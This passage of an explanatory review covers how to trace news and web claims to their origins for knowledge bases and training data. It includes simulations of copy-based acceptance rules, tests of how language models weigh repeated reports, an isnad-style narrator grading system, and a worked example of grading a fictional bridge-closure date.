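Metales and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on a simulated 30-day stream of news containing 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Half of the true claims had one origin, 30% had two and 20% had three. The researchers based the number of copies of each true report on real news, so most of these reports had no copies.

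In separate runs, the false claims came from one origin with ten exact copies, one origin with ten reworded copies, or two colluding sources that did not copy each other. A simulated detector grouped apparent copies into sets called chains. It linked 92% of exact copies and none of the reworded ones to their original, the same rates the researchers had measured on real articles.

The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted. The last two rows use an artificial judge that gives the right verdict 90% of the time.

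| Rule | True claims (%) | False, exact copies (%) | False, reworded copies (%) | False, collusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any report | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Require three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Require two separate chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| phi4 judges every report | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| phi4 judges one report per chain | 50 | 33 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges every report | 85 | 75 | 80 | 69 |
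| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges one report per chain | 84 | 65 | 80 | 69 |
| Artificial judge | 90 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Artificial judge, and require two chains | 44 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Requiring three reports before accepting a claim was worse than accepting everything. The rule let in every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true claims, so 58% of the accepted claims were false, compared with 25% without the rule. It stopped collusion only because the simulated liars worked in pairs, and a third liar would have met the threshold.

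Requiring two chains rejected every true claim that had a single origin, which was half of the true claims. When the researchers raised that share to 80%, the rule accepted only 22% of all true claims. It also accepted 57% of the copied false claims, because any copy that the detector missed looked like a second origin. The chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With 50 copies it would be 98%, so an attacker can make a false claim more likely to be accepted by posting more copies.

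Showing a language model one report per chain worked better. Across the four models tested, the share of copied false claims accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and few true claims were lost. But some models still did poorly. When Llama 3.2 saw every report, 41% of the claims it accepted were false. Removing copies lowered this to 33%, which is still worse than accepting every claim.

The artificial judge did far better, even without counting origins. Also requiring two chains cut the copied false claims it accepted from 12% to 8%, but halved the true claims it accepted. In this test, the quality of the check mattered more than the number of origins. This supports including reliability and checks in the third premise, and is evidence against any rule that uses origins alone.

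The simulation is artificial in some ways. Each report was a single sentence, and the program chose at random which copies the detector missed. The judge's errors were also random, whereas real fact-checkers may make the same mistakes as the sources they check.

### Whether origins can be traced

Rewording and collusion are the main reasons to doubt that people or software can trace claims to their origins. Metales and colleagues ran a more realistic test by inserting the claims into 15,084 real news articles. They ran the detectors on the first 2,500 characters of each article and added the detector for new names and numbers. Some of the rewritten articles also contained invented details.

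| Rule | True claims (%) | False, exact copies (%) | False, reworded (%) | False, reworded with invented details (%) | False, collusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require two separate chains | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |
| phi4 judges every report | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4 judges one report per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |

The figures for exact copies are too favourable, because the researchers used the same wording detector to find those groups of copies. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem and are much better than in the simulation. One reason is that a rewrite can match any copy already in the chain, even if it doesn't match the original. However, the test reused only 20 sets of rewrites, all from phi4.

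Removing copies can also do more harm than it did with phi4. Llama 3.2 accepted 62% of the reworded false claims when it was given every report and 9% when it was given one per chain, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had increased its acceptance of those as well.

These results support a limited version of the fourth premise. Software can find most exact copies and many machine rewrites. It is much worse at finding articles that journalists wrote from the same press release, and it can't detect collusion by comparing texts. Checking the claim itself is a more dependable defence against collusion, because a false date of birth conflicts with the birth certificate no matter how many people agreed to repeat it.

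Two apparent origins are therefore useful evidence, but they shouldn't settle a claim that someone has a strong reason to fake.

### Counting each origin once

Even when it is clear which reports share an origin, someone has to decide how much weight to give the extra ones. A common instruction is to count each source once. This is correct for exact copies, but Shao and colleagues found that it can make a good model less accurate when reports are only partly dependent.

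In the test, each source has a hidden view of the right answer and gives three reports, any of which may misstate that view. The source is like an inspector who examines a machine once, then dictates three notes and may make a slip in each. Together, the notes help a reader work out what the inspector concluded, but not whether the conclusion was right.

Let *a* be the probability that the source's view is correct, and *e* the probability that a report misstates it. If all three reports say yes, the probabilities of seeing them are

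P(three yes | true) = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

P(three yes | false) = (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

When the reports have a correlation of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. The two probabilities are then 0.387 and 0.135, so the three reports together multiply the odds by 2.87. A single report that is right 65% of the time multiplies them by 1.86. The ratio of the logarithms of these two multipliers is 1.7, so the three reports are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

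Three reports count as three if the source's view is always right and all the errors are separate slips. They count as one if they never misstate the source's view, because they are then effectively copies. Between these extremes, further reports soon stop helping. With a correlation of 0.3, any number of reports could at most reveal the source's view, which is right 74.9% of the time. That is equivalent to about 1.8 independent reports.

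The researchers told each model to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows typical errors, converted from mean squared errors, in percentage points from the correct probability. The first three error columns are exact calculations for a program that follows each rule perfectly.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Count every report | Count the earliest report | Count the source's majority answer | Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 5.5, told to count the earliest |
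|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no errors when they were not told to count only one report per source. When the reports were independent, both models followed that instruction in all 744 problems, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044 (equivalent to a typical error of 21 percentage points) because the rule discards evidence. For example, if the odds start even and all six reports from two sources say yes, the correct probability is 97.6%, but counting one report per source gives 77.5%.

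Haiku benefited from the instruction when the reports were copies or near-copies, because it had been giving them too much weight. GPT-6 Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 problems with independent reports, but it still improved slightly. Without the instruction it had often repeated the starting probability, so even a poor attempt to follow the rule brought its answers closer to what the evidence supported. A developer who measured only how well a model followed the rule would therefore have ranked these four models in the wrong order.

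Taking each source's majority answer gives smaller errors than taking its earliest report, which may contain a slip. The researchers calculated this but did not test instructing the models to do it. They tested a milder note, which said that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source may add something. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with exact copies.

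Shao and colleagues recommend testing an instruction on questions with known answers and adopting it for a given model only if that model improves. Their results suggest that a verification record should note how reports are related as well as which ones share a source. Two reprints of an interview should count as one report, but two interviews with the same witness may deserve slightly more weight, because the second could reveal a misunderstanding in the first.

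### Grading everyone who handled a claim

After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, people passed on sayings attributed to him, and Muslim scholars developed a detailed system for judging these reports. Each saying, or hadith, came with its isnad, the chain of people who had transmitted it. Scholars also kept records of how honest and accurate each transmitter was.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts this system to knowledge bases that language models compile. A narrator can be a website, a person, a text-extraction program or a particular version of a model. Each narrator gets a grade in each subject, from reliable to rejected. A chain gets the grade of its lowest-graded narrator, and a missing step makes the whole chain weak. A second, independent chain can raise a claim's grade, but two weak chains can't make it reliable.

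A separate check compares the claim with the rest of the knowledge base. The two results together determine what happens to the claim.

| Chain of narrators | Content is consistent | Content contradicts other claims | Checker can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all reliable | Use | Send to a person | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, some ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
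| Weak or incomplete | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Includes a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Raja's example is the claim that a photon's momentum is Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. A reliable program extracted the claim from a reliable textbook, but a new version of a model then processed it, and nobody has graded that version yet. The knowledge base also contains a page that gives momentum as mass times velocity without saying when that formula applies. The system finds a contradiction and holds the claim. A physicist sees that the formulas are right in different circumstances and adds those circumstances to both pages. Counting sources would not have resolved the contradiction, because neither formula was wrong.

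The newsroom rule is much simpler and depends on editors knowing their sources. Raja's system also covers the software between a source and a reader. Two newspapers may report a story independently, but their agreement is worthless if the same faulty program extracts both articles and drops the word "not". Hadith scholars looked for a similar weakness, where several apparently separate chains of transmission had passed through one person.

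Grading a chain by its worst narrator can overstate the reliability of a long chain, even when every narrator is good, because small errors add up. If each of four steps preserves a claim correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain does so only 81% of the time.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Four simulated narrators corrupted the claims at rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The system gave three of them sensible grades but never graded the worst, because too few of that narrator's claims were checked in each subject. The same could easily happen with small websites, leaving unreliable ones ungraded and accurate ones with no way to earn trust.

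The system released no corrupted claims, but in the main comparison it released at most 4.8% of the claims. The content checker compared words and was inconclusive for most sentences, so the system held those claims back. It also quarantined 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected narrator, although most were probably intact. The test shows that software can keep such records and trace each decision to a particular grade, but not that the system beats a simpler one that releases the same number of claims.

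Grading people also raises fairness questions, especially if the grades affect their work. Raja suggests open criteria and a way for people to contest their grades, but leaves the details to others.

### One claim through a graded record

A dataset builder could start with a much simpler record that gives each claim one of four grades. The builder would grade claims in the same article separately, because the author may have checked one fact and copied another from a press release.

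Suppose 30 web pages state that the fictional Alder Bridge closed on 4 March 2024.

| Grade | What the record shows | What the builder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Thirty pages state the date, but nobody has traced them | Keep the text, limit repeats, and leave the claim out of question-and-answer data |
| One origin | The pages found so far lead back to one newspaper article | Keep one full version and name the newspaper in any text derived from it |
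| Separate origins | The newspaper and a bus driver appear to have reported the date separately | Use the claim in derived text, but check it first if an error could cause harm |
| Checked against a primary record | Someone has compared the date with the council's road log | State the date as fact if the log confirms it, or correct it if not |

At first the claim is unchecked. It appears on 30 pages, which shows how widely it has spread, but the builder shouldn't be more confident in it for that reason. Copy detection and credit lines then connect 29 of the pages to an article in the local newspaper. If the odds started even and the newspaper is right about such details 80% of the time, the odds in favour of the claim are now 4 to 1.

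The remaining page is a blog by a bus driver who remembers the diversion. If the driver is right 70% of the time and wrote the post independently, the odds rise to 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The builder upgrades the claim to "separate origins", but notes that nobody has asked the driver or the newspaper where they got the exact date.

Someone then checks the council's road log and finds that the claim was false, because the contractor arrived a day late and the bridge closed on 5 March. The newspaper and the driver had both taken the 4th from the council's advance notice, so their reports had a single origin.

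Because the record links the pages, the builder can apply the correction to all 30 at once, and to any questions and answers a model has generated from them. Deleting the wrong date may not be enough if a model has already learned it. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capital cities suggest that adding accurate text about the bridge to later training could help.

A primary record can also be wrong or forged, as the Niger documents were, so the entry should name the document, who checked it and when. It should cover only what the document can show. The council's log is good evidence of when the bridge closed, but not of whether the repairs were necessary.

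The builder should store the grade separately from the text, because models often drop warnings written into prose when they summarise it. During retrieval, a search tool can then pass the grade to the model along with the page. It is less clear how to use grades in pretraining. A builder can use them to choose which text to include or repeat, but none of the experiments described here tested whether a model learns to trust a claim less when a label marks it as unchecked.

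Nobody can look up every claim in billions of documents. Software could assign provisional grades, leaving people to check claims that could cause harm or that the builder plans to repeat many times in training. People would check a drug dose or an emergency phone number, but rarely the closing date of a small bridge.
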